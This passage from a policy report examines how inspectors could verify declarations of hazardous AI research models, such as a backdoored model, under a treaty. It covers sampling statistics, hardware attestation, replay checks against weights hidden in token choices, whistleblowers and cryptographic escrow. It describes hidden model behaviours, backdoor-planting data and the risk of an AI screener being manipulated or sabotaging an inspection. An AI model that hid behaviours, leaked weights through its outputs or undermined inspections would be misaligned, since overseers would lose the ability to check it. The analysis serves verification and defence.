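If N entries include k false ones and inspectors check n at random, the chance that they find at least one false entry is

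P = 1 − C(N − k, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible samples that contain only true entries. For a list of 200 it gives:

| False entries | Chance of finding one, 50 checked | Chance of finding one, 100 checked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 50% |
| 2 | 44% | 75% |
| 5 | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 95% | 99.9% |

A random sample of 50 of the 200 entries is likely to expose a state that routinely files false entries, but it will probably miss a single false one. Inspectors would have to check 190 entries to have a 95% chance of finding it in one inspection. If the entry stays false and they draw a new sample each time, they have a 68% chance of finding it within four inspections and a 94% chance within ten.

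The length of the list has little effect on the chance of finding a false entry. If a larger state declared 2,000 models and 5% of the entries were false, a sample of 50 would still find at least one of them about 93% of the time.

The International Atomic Energy Agency plans its sampling of nuclear material on the same principle. It decides how much missing material it wants to be able to notice, which for plutonium is 8 kilograms, roughly what a first bomb would need. From this it works out how many containers somebody would have to tamper with to obtain that much. The usual approximation for the sample size is

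n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/k))

where β is the chance of missing the diversion that the Agency is willing to accept. For 200 containers, 10 of them tampered with, and a β of 5%, it gives 52, close to the figure in the table. The Agency also uses quick, crude measurements on many containers and slow, precise ones on a few, much as inspectors of models would hash every file and test only some.

The method suits plutonium better than it suits models. If each container holds one kilogram, a thief has to tamper with at least eight, so k is never very small. A state that wants to misdescribe a dangerous model has to falsify only one entry.

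Inspectors would do better to check all the most dangerous models and sample the rest. Suppose they can check 50 of 200 declared models, and 20 of the 200 are fine-tuned for weapons or intrusion tasks. If they check all 20 and draw the other 30 at random from the remaining 180, they are certain to examine any false entry among the dangerous models. The chance of examining a false entry elsewhere falls from 25% to 17%, which seems a good trade.

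These figures assume that an inspector who examines a false entry will recognise it. Inspectors would almost always recognise a wrong hash, but they could miss a hidden behaviour. The best-equipped auditing agent in the AuditBench experiments found the hidden behaviour 58% of the time. If inspectors did as well, their chance of exposing at least one falsely described model in a sample of 50 would drop from 25% to about 15% when there is one such model, and from 95% to about 80% when there are ten.

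Most of the errors inspectors find by sampling will probably be honest mistakes, since a laboratory with something to hide could leave a model undeclared. Correcting them is still worthwhile, because inspectors can hardly recognise an undeclared file if the records of the declared ones are unreliable.

### Showing which weights are in use

A laboratory could keep the declared H-0031 on disk for inspectors to hash and run another model on its servers. Hardware attestation is meant to rule this out. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, describe how it works in a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that other software on the machine can neither read nor alter. The manufacturer builds in a secret signing key. The inspector sends a fresh random number, called a nonce, and the hardware returns

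σ = Sign(hash of the program, nonce)

The inspector checks the signature with the matching public key and compares the program's hash with that of the approved program. The nonce prevents the laboratory from replaying an old answer. To cover the weights as well, the approved program would hash them as it loads them and include that hash in the signed statement for the inspector to compare with the declaration.

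Large cloud companies already rent out such hardware, in versions fast enough for language models, but the inspector has to trust the company that made it. Duddu and He assume that everyone trusts the manufacturer, such as Intel or Nvidia, and they leave out side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from a chip's timing or power use. Both assumptions are reasonable for two hospitals comparing patient records, but a Chinese inspector would find it much harder to rely on a signing key installed by an American company. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of on-chip verification, and warns that states may have to replace insecure chips.

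The same work covers devices outside the chips, which engineers could add to existing hardware. Some would tap the data passing between chips, and others would take measurements such as power use. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose combining purpose-built devices in data centres with a separate data centre that both sides have checked, where confidential tests could run. They judge that nobody could verify rules on data-centre computing today, but that verification would be possible after about five years of serious effort.

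An inspector can also check a model by repeating some of its past work. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) bases this kind of check on how a language model chooses each token. The model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software draws a random number to pick one. The random numbers come from a seed, so anyone with the seed, the prompt and the weights can repeat the draw.

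Suppose H-0031 gives "return" a probability of 0.5, "print" 0.3 and "raise" 0.2, and the random number is 0.62. The software adds up the probabilities in order until the total passes 0.62, which happens at "print". If the laboratory's log shows "raise", the declared model and procedure probably did not produce that answer. But if the random number had been 0.4999, a tiny rounding difference between two chips could have changed the choice from "return" to "print". Rinberg and colleagues therefore estimate how likely each logged token is under ordinary rounding differences, and flag only those that are too unlikely.

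Checking an answer this way is typically three to ten times as fast as generating it, because the checker already has the whole text and can process all the tokens at once instead of one by one.

Rinberg and colleagues developed the method to stop theft. Somebody who controls a server could hide pieces of a model's weights in the wording of its ordinary answers, but only by choosing tokens that the lottery would not have chosen. In tests on four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, the method worked best on the largest, where it cut the information a thief could hide to less than 0.5% of the amount possible without the check, with a false-alarm rate below 1%. They estimate that stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. The method protects small models less. At the same volume of traffic, a thief could take H-0031 in about 20 minutes without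 the check and in under three days with it, though few laboratories produce nearly that much text.

For a treaty, the check is more useful for catching a substituted model. With 300 tokens, a closely related method could detect almost perfectly that a server was using a copy compressed to four bits per weight. If inspectors drew 1,000 logged answers at random and all passed, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of the logged answers came from another model, provided the test catches every such answer it checks.

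Other methods are weaker or much slower. Some have the model read the logged text again and check whether its internal activity matches the recorded activity. But an operator could write any text and then calculate the matching activity, so a match does not show that the model wrote the text. A zero-knowledge proof would avoid this problem, but for a model the size of Llama 2, generating the proof takes hundreds to thousands of seconds per token, so a 500-token answer would need at least 14 hours.

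To repeat a model's answers, inspectors need the weights, the prompts, the seeds and a separate machine they trust. They also depend on the laboratory's log, so they cannot repeat anything the model did while the log was switched off. Attestation has a similar gap, since a chip can sign statements only about its own work and would miss work done on a chip in another building.

### What sampling cannot tell an inspector

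*Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides verification into two parts. The first is confirming that declared activity follows the rules, which means checking that models and outputs were produced as claimed and that the models have the required properties. The second is confirming that there is no undeclared activity in known or hidden data centres. Everything described so far belongs to the first part.

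The sampling formula does not help with the second part because N counts only the entries on the list. A perfect result should therefore not make an inspector much more confident that the list is complete, and it might even be a sign of careful preparation.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes six kinds of evidence for finding undeclared activity. Three come from chips and the devices around them, and three from people: whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work. The paper deliberately limits its scope to the use of thousands of AI chips for several months, because rules at that scale can cover frontier models without intruding on smaller work.

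Running 1,000 chips for two months takes 1.44 million chip-hours. Training H-0031 took about 0.3, or roughly one five-millionth as much. Such a small job could go unnoticed even inside a monitored data centre. If power meters let inspectors account for 99% of the work on 1,000 chips, the remaining 1% is 240 chip-hours a day, enough to train 800 models like H-0031.

Training is even easier to hide outside a monitored data centre. Scher cites a 2025 study by Barnett of the innovations behind the large models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of the innovations took less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide, or around 10²¹ operations. Scher calls work on this scale effectively undetectable because no known method could reliably find every such group of chips in the world. H-0031 needed about 1/2,400 as many operations.

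Chip monitoring would still matter for some artifacts. A laboratory that used a large model as its base would need several chips to run it, and might want thousands to put a dangerous version to work. Inspectors could then catch the use of an undeclared model even if they had missed its creation. For a small model organism stored on a disk, they have to rely on people.

### Whistleblowers, interviews, searches and spies

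Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the most effective ways to find covert AI projects. Whistleblower programmes are also easy to set up. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, pays informants 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects, keeps them anonymous and protects them from retaliation. It has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests also offering asylum to the informant's family. An inspectorate would need its own reward fund, because a state that breaks a treaty usually pays no fine to share with the informant.

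Insider reporting is more likely to expose a secret when more people know it. Suppose each person who knows has a 2% chance per year of reporting it, independently of the others. With 200 people, the chance that at least one reports it within a year is about 98%. With three, it is about 6%. A secret project to build a superintelligent system would probably involve hundreds of people, but a graduate student could make a model like H-0031 alone.

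Laboratories are likely to have fewer employees who could report their work as AI agents take over more of the research. Scher notes that AI research used to need both human experts and computing power, and that it will need only computing power once AI systems are good enough at it.

Interviews have a clear precedent in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives inspectors the right to question staff at a facility. An inspector might separately ask three members of Laboratory L which models they had worked on that month, then compare their answers with the declaration and the computer logs. People who are hiding something have to agree on a story and remember it. But Scher suggests that an interviewee's own government might oversee the interview to guard against misconduct, and few employees would admit to a secret state project in front of one of that state's officials. Lie detectors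 would add little, because scientists have not established that polygraph tests are reliable for screening, even though American intelligence agencies require their staff to take them.

A search can produce stronger evidence. Inspectors are unlikely to find a hidden memory stick, but they may find traces of the work. Researchers write down ideas, compare failed runs and send one another results, so work on an undeclared model often leaves notes, training data and log files on several machines. The declared hashes would help inspectors decide which files to look at first.

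The difficulty is getting permission to search. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member state can demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of any facility in another member state, and the inspected state has no right to refuse. No state has ever used this power. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari argue in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* that states hold back when the suspect has a powerful ally. The paper proposes letting unusual computing activity trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation.

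That trigger would not work for H-0031, whose training looks like any other small job. A treaty on hazardous research models would need triggers that suit small files. The inspectorate might be obliged to search, for example, when:

- two holders' reports of the same transfer disagree and neither can explain it;
- a leaked model turns out to descend from a laboratory's private base model;
- two informants independently describe the same undeclared model.

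Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve searches. This would slow searches down, which is a drawback when someone can delete a file in seconds. But it would also make it harder for a state to use searches as cover for industrial espionage, and many states would probably not agree to them without some such protection.

Without needing anyone's permission, intelligence agencies can intercept messages, recruit informants, and track spending on chip rentals and new staff. Arms-control treaties have protected part of this work. In a database of 33 treaties, Andersson Sundén and colleagues found ten clauses that forbid interference with the other side's monitoring and seven that forbid concealment. All of these clauses are in treaties between two parties, so including one in a treaty with many members would be new.

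Harack and colleagues are less hopeful than Scher about what intelligence agencies can achieve, pointing out that states cannot reliably learn the details of one another's computing without cooperation. The two views are partly compatible. An agency may well learn that a laboratory has a secret team, because teams need money, offices and recruits, but it has little chance of noticing one more file on a laboratory's disk. If it does notice the file, it may be unwilling to say how, which makes its accusation easy to dismiss.

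An inspectorate could also check declarations against public information, which takes less effort to gather. The International Atomic Energy Agency already searches the scientific literature for signs of undeclared nuclear work. An inspectorate could read AI papers the same way and ask about any model organism they describe that has not been declared. This would catch researchers who forgot to declare a model more often than people who were deliberately hiding one, but most holders of these models are researchers who want to publish.

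None of these methods gives a figure comparable to the 95% in the sampling table. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* calls the effectiveness of all three kinds of evidence from people unclear. The methods are more useful together, since a tip from an informant can justify a search, and the search may turn up a log that contradicts an interview. A laboratory that hides one small model and tells nobody would probably still escape detection.

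### Outsiders inside the companies

Someone who works in a laboratory every day hears about projects that a visiting inspector would not think to ask about. Scher therefore proposes full-time auditors at high-risk organisations, modelled on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has kept resident inspectors at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. In the autumn of 2026, AI companies began trying something similar.

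On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic reasoned that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help malicious people or competitors, but that outsiders could see it and report their conclusions. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

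The first results show how much a company may still withhold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

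An earlier METR study, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was done under stricter terms. It drew on a single internal document, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication but redacted nothing. Reviewers who see little secret material have little to redact. An inspectorate with deep access should expect the same treatment METR received in the later review, and should insist on the same right to disclose what it had to leave out.

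OpenAI took a narrower approach. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Six people from Apollo will spend four months inside the company, studying whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment. They may look at training, evaluations and internal use, within agreed limits. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses that its staff may publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work. Transluce's pilot, described in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, lasts six weeks and covers OpenAI's internal alignment tests.

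NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found these terms much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised OpenAI for its choice of assessors and for acting voluntarily, but agreed that the arrangement fell short of Altman's 12 September pledge.

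The limits on scope would matter a great deal to an inspector of hazardous models. Assessors who may review only a company's alignment tests would probably see the model organisms used in those tests, but they would have no reason to look at what the cybersecurity team keeps on its own disks. METR's employee-like access is closer to what an inspector would need to check that a declaration is complete, although METR is using it to judge risks, not to draw up an inventory.

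The US government has meanwhile asked companies to hire auditors. In late September, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that by the end of the month each company would form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety (Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The companies also agreed to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, noted that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

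If auditors do start work at all six companies, a treaty could add to their contracts a duty to report any hazardous research model that the company has not declared. Replacing auditors chosen by the company with inspectors who answer to an international body would be harder. Anthropic let in an American non-profit that it already knew. It might be less willing to admit a team that included a Chinese government engineer, and the US government certainly would be. These arrangements also don't cover universities or small laboratories, where many model organisms are made.

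### Who would do the inspecting

An inspectorate for 2,000 laboratories would not have to be very large. Suppose a team of three visits each laboratory once a year, and each visit takes five working days, including travel and the report. That is 30,000 person-days a year, or 150 inspectors working 200 days each. Resident teams of six, like METR's at Anthropic, at the 20 largest companies would add 120 inspectors. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that about 100 staff enforce the Chemical Weapons Convention, and count some 3,000 verification activities a year by the International Atomic Energy Agency at more than 1,300 facilities.

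Finding 270 people with the right skills would be harder. Inspectors at the two existing agencies earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on the most advanced models may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Nuclear and chemical inspectors have fewer well-paid alternatives in industry. Raising all 270 salaries from $130,000 to $500,000 would add about $100 million a year, a small sum for governments that consider the danger serious. The obstacle is more likely to be political, because an international body would have to pay its AI inspectors several times as much as its other staff.

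Not every inspector needs to be an expert. A technician can hash files, check custody records and watch disks being shredded. Experts are needed to judge whether a model is dangerous, design tests for hidden behaviour and tell whether a laboratory's explanation makes sense. Andersson Sundén and colleagues regard this kind of judgement as a difference from some earlier inspections, which checked whether a particular substance was present.

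The procedures would also need constant revision. The Chemical Weapons Convention's 1997 procedures still largely work because chemical weapons have not changed much, but AI capabilities change substantially every 6 to 24 months. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose continuous remote monitoring of computing as the main layer of an AI inspection system, with visits as a backup. For hazardous research models, visits would have to be the main layer, because remote monitoring would show almost nothing. Relying on visits makes the shortage of experts more serious than it would be under a treaty on large training runs.

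AI systems could do some of the checking. Scher proposes that they screen all the code, experiment logs and documents at high-risk organisations, and pass on only what bears on compliance. A system that read every experiment log at Laboratory L could flag a fine-tuning run with no matching entry in the declaration, which no human team would have time to look for. Inspectors would need to be sure that the system had received all the logs, that nobody could manipulate it into ignoring something, and that it was not itself sabotaging the inspection.

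Staff turnover is a further problem. Inspectors at the OPCW have to leave after seven years, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues blame the rule for a loss of expertise. Departing AI inspectors would also know in detail what many competing laboratories were working on, and some of those laboratories would be eager to hire them. An inspectorate would need something like the cooling-off periods in OpenAI's rules for its assessors, but former inspectors would still remember which experiments had failed when the period ended.

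## What declarations reveal to rivals and how to limit it

A declaration puts a laboratory's secrets in writing from the day the laboratory files it, whereas an inspector may carry them out in memory. Rival governments, competing companies and thieves would all like to read the register. They would learn only a little from the entry for H-0031, but they could learn a great deal from an entry for a model built inside a leading AI company.

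### What each field gives away

Nobody can reconstruct a model's weights from its hash, but anyone who has a copy of the file can hash it and look for a match. A spy who had copied hundreds of unlabelled files from Laboratory L could use the register to pick out the hazardous ones. A thief selling a weapons model could point to the declared hash to convince a buyer that it was genuine. If a laboratory had downloaded its model, a rival could find out which one by hashing the public models on Hugging Face. The inspectorate should therefore not publish the hash of any model that isn't already public. Similarity fingerprints reveal more than hashes do. For example, one that contains a figure for every layer shows how many layers the model has.

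Naming Alder-7B as the base model reveals nothing to rivals, because anyone can download it. A company that made a deceptive model by fine-tuning its next flagship would have to disclose that the flagship existed and was far enough along by the filing date to be worth fine-tuning. The company could write a code number on the form and give the real name only to the inspectorate, but rivals who saw that number on 15 entries would still know that the company was working hard on an unreleased model.

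The description of the training data is almost a recipe for the model. H-0031's entry shows that 4,000 examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a seven-billion-parameter model, and it names a commercial model that would generate them.

A reader can learn more about which safeguards a laboratory doubts from a series of purpose statements than from any single statement. If the laboratory twice extended its test of a detection method and then declared six new models for testing the same method, a reader would guess that the method kept failing.

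A thief could use the list of holders to locate the models and the security level beside each name to choose which holder to target first. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* discusses a similar risk, that an enemy could use registers of data centres to choose military targets. It notes that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite the same risk. That precedent is less reassuring for models because the theft of a file may go unnoticed, whereas bombing a base is an obvious act of war.

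Dates and totals show the pace of a programme. An entry for a model like OpenAI's deliberately dangerous version of gpt-oss, with a retention date six weeks away, would suggest a new product was coming. If a country's declared intrusion models rose from 5 to 40 in three months, its rivals would wonder why, and some might respond by building more of their own.

### Guessing what a hash hides

Hashing the plain fields does not hide them from rivals if they have few possible values. Suppose the treaty lists 50 standard purposes, and Laboratory L files the hash of the one that applies. A rival can hash all 50 and see which one matches. The same method works on a retention date, because a date within the next ten years has only about 3,650 possible values.

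Hashing several fields together hardly helps. With 1,000 likely base models, 50 purposes, 5 security levels and 3,650 dates, the number of possible records is

1,000 × 50 × 5 × 3,650 ≈ 913 million

A graphics card that computes 10 billion hashes a second could try a billion possibilities in a tenth of a second. Some websites protect passwords with deliberately slow hash functions, but these would not protect an entry chosen from a short list. If each hash took a minute, a rival could still try all 50 possible purposes in 50 minutes.

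A secret salt, the random number in a commitment, makes the purpose harder to guess. If the salt has 128 bits, the rival has to try 2¹²⁸ salts for every possible purpose. The laboratory must keep the salt secret until it opens the field. Websites usually store a password's salt next to the hash, where it mainly stops attackers from preparing one table of hashes for all users. A salt stored that way would not protect a list of 50 purposes.

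The salt also has to be long. In *Verification Without a Treaty*, Patton and Podvig (2025) propose that a state publish a hashed list of its empty missile silos, with a long random salt in each entry. The salts in their printed example have only ten digits, presumably to keep it readable. With 300 silos and ten-digit salts, there are 3 trillion possible entries, and the same graphics card could try them all in five minutes if the state published the full hashes.

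Each field needs its own salt. If Laboratory L used one salt throughout, two models with the same base model would have identical commitments for that field, and opening one field would make all the others guessable. The laboratory should also choose new salts for each declaration; otherwise, a rival could see which fields had changed since the last one.

The laboratory therefore has to store many random salts, and if it loses one, it can no longer open that field. The treaty would have to count a field that nobody can open as undeclared. Otherwise, any laboratory could avoid revealing a field by saying that it had lost the salt.

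### The escrow designed for North Korea

With salted commitments, a state can file a complete declaration at the start and reveal it a little at a time. The scheme that Philippe and colleagues designed for North Korea, which they call a cryptographic escrow, does this in five steps:

1. North Korea lays a grid over its map, from 37.5 to 43.5 degrees north and from 124 to 131 degrees east, with a point at every sixtieth of a degree. This gives (7 × 60) × (6 × 60) = 151,200 points.
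2. It writes each point's column and row as binary numbers and joins them into an 18-bit key. The far corner, column 420 and row 360, becomes 110100100 followed by 101101000.
3. It builds a Merkle tree in which the key is a set of directions. At each fork, the next bit determines which branch to take, so every point on the map leads to its own leaf.
4. It places a commitment in every leaf. At the 100 to 200 points where it is expected to have sites, the commitment covers a description of the site. Everywhere else it covers a statement that nothing is there. From outside, all the leaves look alike.
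5. It hands over the root of the tree, which is short enough to write on a piece of paper.

The description of a site has layers, so that North Korea can admit that a site exists without listing what is in it. For a weapons store, the inner message m₁ and the outer message m₀ would contain:

- m₁: the numbers of warheads and missiles, and the amounts and types of uranium and plutonium
- m₀: a random number from North Korea, a random number from the inspectors, the type of site, its coordinates, its status, and H(m₁)
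- leaf: H(m₀)

North Korea could open m₀ during the talks and m₁ just before an inspection. The inner message, m₁, also needs a secret random number. Without one, once m₀ was open, anyone could hash likely inventories until one matched H(m₁). To prove that a message belongs to the declaration, North Korea supplies 18 other hashes from the tree (576 bytes), which reveal nothing about the other points.

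Philippe and colleagues imagine this happening during a freeze, in which North Korea stops producing weapons material and agrees not to move weapons between sites. It then opens the sites one at a time as negotiations advance. Each successful inspection gives the Americans more confidence in the rest of the declaration, and if the talks fail, they have learned about only the sites already opened.

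The Americans would learn most if they could choose sites at random, though North Korea might prefer to begin with well-known sites. Drawing random points from the map would be impractical, because with 150 sites among 151,200 points, only about one draw in 1,000 would hit a site.

Patton and Podvig avoid this by selecting silos from a list instead of a map. In their example, a state with 300 silos promises to arm no more than 100 of them. It publishes 200 commitments, each naming an empty silo. Every six months, a public source of random numbers, such as the one run by the University of Chile, selects two entries. The state opens both, which helps to catch a list that names the same silo twice, and then shows that one of the two silos is empty, in view of commercial satellites. Outsiders learn that at most 100 silos are armed, but not the actual number. Patton and Podvig estimate that the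 procedure would disclose 20 empty silos in ten years. Since the state opens two entries each time, the true figure could be as high as 40.

The map is better for testing whether the declaration is complete. When the United States asks about a suspicious place, North Korea has to open the leaf for that place. If the leaf describes a site, inspectors can visit the site later. If the leaf is empty, North Korea has to accept a special inspection to show that nothing forbidden is happening there. North Korea doesn't know in advance which places the United States will ask about, so leaving a site out is risky.

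Such questions also give information to both sides. The Americans reveal which places their intelligence agencies are watching, and the North Koreans confirm a target. Anyone who could ask unlimited questions could eventually reconstruct the whole map, so a treaty would need to limit them. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country, and a limit on questions could work the same way.

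When the state updates its declaration, it signs the new root together with a hash of the last signed declaration:

Sₜ = Sign(rootₜ ‖ H(Sₜ₋₁))

Here Sₜ is the signed declaration for period t. As with Perry and Zhukov's linked warhead records, the state cannot later swap an old declaration for a more convenient one.

A state could start such a chain before any treaty exists. *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (Glaser and Philippe, 2017) suggests that nuclear powers make cryptographic commitments now to the numbers, types and locations of their warheads, while keeping the details secret. Years later, the records could help prove the history of a particular weapon. AI laboratories could do the same with their research models at almost no cost.

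### Adapting the escrow to models

Opening a declaration in stages works as well for models as for missile bases. The outer layer of H-0031's entry could contain its category and retention date. A second layer, with the holders and hashes, would stay closed until inspectors were about to visit. A third layer, with the exact purpose and the description of the data, could be opened only at the laboratory.

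The state could also hide how many models it has. If it has 200, it could build a tree with 1,024 places and fill the other 824 with dummy commitments. Random inspections would still reveal the approximate number. Inspectors would have to draw about 256 places to reach 50 real entries, and the share of real entries in that sample would let them estimate the number of models to within about 45 either way. Revealing this is probably acceptable if only the inspectorate sees the estimate.

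Proving that a model is absent from the declaration is harder, because a model has no coordinates to determine its place in the tree. The obvious substitute is the hash of its weights. A 256-bit hash would lead to one of 2²⁵⁶ leaves, but the state would not have to store them all.

A simple way to prove that a file is not on the declared list is to sort the hashes and commit to the sorted list. Suppose an inspector asks about a file whose hash begins with 73, and the closest declared hashes begin with 5c and 9a. The state shows that these two are next to each other in the list, so the file's hash cannot be there. Every such answer reveals two real hashes. For trees that would be too large, Philippe and colleagues point to zero-knowledge sets, which Micali, Rabin and Kilian published in 2003. These let a state prove that an item is or isn't in a committed set without revealing anything else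 about the set, not even its size.

Suppose an inspector finds three files on a disk at University U and asks whether each is in the declaration:

| File | What the state can prove | What the inspector learns |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of H-0031 | Declared | Which entry to open |
| H-0031 compressed to four bits per weight | Not declared | Only that this exact file has no entry |
| A backdoored model that nobody reported | Not declared | Only that this exact file has no entry |

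As with any hash that fails to match, the answer cannot tell the inspector which of the last two files is a violation.

A more basic problem is that an inspector must have a file, or at least know its hash, before asking about it, whereas the United States could ask about a valley it had seen only from orbit. A tree organised by hash therefore helps identify files that somebody has already found but doesn't help find them.

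Using a similarity fingerprint as the key would not fix this, because a tree needs exact keys. The state would have to round the fingerprint, and two nearly identical models could round to different keys.

Indexing the models by location works better. Each leaf of the tree would list the hazardous models stored at one point on a map, as the leaves in the North Korean scheme list weapons. An equally fine grid over the mainland United States would have about 5.2 million points, and a computer could fill the tree in seconds. If an informant reported an undeclared intrusion model in a building, the inspectorate could ask about that location without having seen the file, and an empty leaf would be a reason to search.

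This version still has weaknesses that the original does not. One square mile of San Francisco may contain several AI companies, so the leaves there would need a separate branch for each address. A laboratory can also move a model to another city in minutes, whereas satellites might detect a convoy of warheads. But the state would have committed itself to a claim about a specific place, which inspectors could prove false.

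### Deciding who sees what

An escrow controls when information comes out. A treaty would also have to decide who may read it. For H-0031, the tiers could look like this:

| Reader | What they would see |
|---|---|
| The public | Nothing |
| Other member states | A national total of about 200 models |
| Staff who plan inspections | Category, holders, security level and retention date |
| Inspectors at Laboratory L | The whole entry, with the training data shown only on the laboratory's computers |

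Existing agreements offer models for such rules. The International Atomic Energy Agency's safeguards agreements oblige it to protect commercial and industrial secrets, and its staff can face criminal penalties for leaks. Intelligence alliances use a rule called originator control, which bars a country from passing on a secret without permission from the country that supplied it. Applied to the register, the rule would stop the inspectorate from showing China an American laboratory's entry unless the United States agreed. It would need an exception for evidence of violations, or a guilty state could stop the inspectorate from sharing the proof.

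Tiers can also depend on the site. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, sensitive data centres could have more automated monitoring and fewer visits from foreign inspectors. This might persuade armies and intelligence agencies to take part. But Scher and colleagues admit that countries may consider this arrangement unfair, and a government that wanted to hide a model would put it where inspections are lightest.

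Checking everything on the laboratory's premises prevents inspectors from taking files away, but they can still learn from what they see there. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that inspectors in a data centre could pick up details of the hardware, its vulnerabilities and the security systems around it. For a model as small as H-0031, staff could reduce this risk by bringing the disks to a bare room near the entrance, where inspectors would hash the files on the trusted machine without walking through the rest of the laboratory.

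Inspectors would learn even less if they received only a yes or no answer. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes two ways to do this. The first is confidential computing, which runs an agreed test inside a trusted execution environment and keeps each side's data hidden from the other. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted confidential safety evaluations of this kind with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, but skilled attackers could probably hack existing versions of confidential computing. The second is a small computing cluster that both sides have secured so that a lot of information can go in and almost none can come out.

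A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, and H-0031 has 112 billion bits, so nobody could steal the weights this way, but other secrets are much smaller. An inspector who could choose each question after hearing the last answer could find a test score between 0 and 100 with seven questions, by asking whether it was above 50, then above 25 or 75, and so on. Twenty questions can single out one possibility in a million. The two sides should therefore fix both the questions and their number beforehand. The laboratory would also like to see the questions to check that they are fair, but then it could prepare the model to pass. A compromise is to keep the questions secret but let the laboratory check the rules that the testing program enforces, such as a ban on reading individual weights.

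National totals reveal the least. A state could announce that it held about 200 hazardous models, 20 of them for weapons or intrusion tasks, much as the New START parties reported totals for warheads and launchers. Rounding the figures and publishing them six months late would partly hide the pace of its work. But other states could not check the totals themselves and would have to trust that the inspectorate had.

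A ceiling, such as a promise to hold no more than 30 intrusion models, would reveal even less. It would also be harder to verify than the ceiling on armed silos. Satellites can count 300 silos and watch the state open an empty one, but models don't have to be kept in a comparable set of visible places.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that countries share anonymous channels for reporting accidents. These could be used to report a misused or stolen model without describing the project behind it. Anonymity would offer little protection in a country where only three laboratories could make the model.

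### Spies and inspectorates

Spies will try to find out whatever the inspectorate is allowed to know. On 13 April 2018, Dutch military intelligence disrupted a Russian operation against the OPCW in The Hague, according to the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Russian cyber operation disrupted*. Four officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, had flown in on diplomatic passports and parked a hired car at the hotel next door. ASDNews' *Netherlands Defence Intelligence and Security Service disrupts Russian cyber operation targeting OPCW* (2018) reports that the boot contained equipment for breaking into wifi networks, with the antenna hidden under a jacket. The equipment was running when the Dutch stepped in and escorted the four men out of the country. Russia responded that its accusers were living in a fantasy, according to DW's *Russia tried to hack OPCW, says Netherlands* (2018).

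The nuclear inspectorate has had a similar problem. On 31 May 2025, the International Atomic Energy Agency told its member states it had "conclusive evidence" that Iran had collected and analysed highly confidential Agency documents. Iran called the accusation slanderous and said the Agency had produced no proof (Middle East Online, *Grossi says Iran obtaining IAEA documents is 'bad'*). Rafael Grossi, the Agency's head, said the incident dated back several years (Shafaq News, *IAEA director accuses Iran of breaching trust*, 2025). The Agency's report to its members was also confidential, but journalists were quoting from it within ten days, so anything an inspectorate sends to all its members is likely to leak.

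A state under inspection has reason to want to know what the inspectors know. A register of hazardous models would also attract people with no interest in the treaty, because they could use it to find models worth stealing.

The escrow offers some protection against theft. If laboratories file commitments and keep the salts themselves, a thief who copies the inspectorate's database gets mostly meaningless numbers. To preserve this protection, inspectors would have to read the opened fields at the laboratory and take away only a note that they matched the commitments. The inspectorate would still need a readable list of holders to plan its visits, and a thief would want that list most. It could keep the list on a computer with no network connection, which would at least prevent a wireless attack from nearby.

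### Whether the remaining leakage is acceptable

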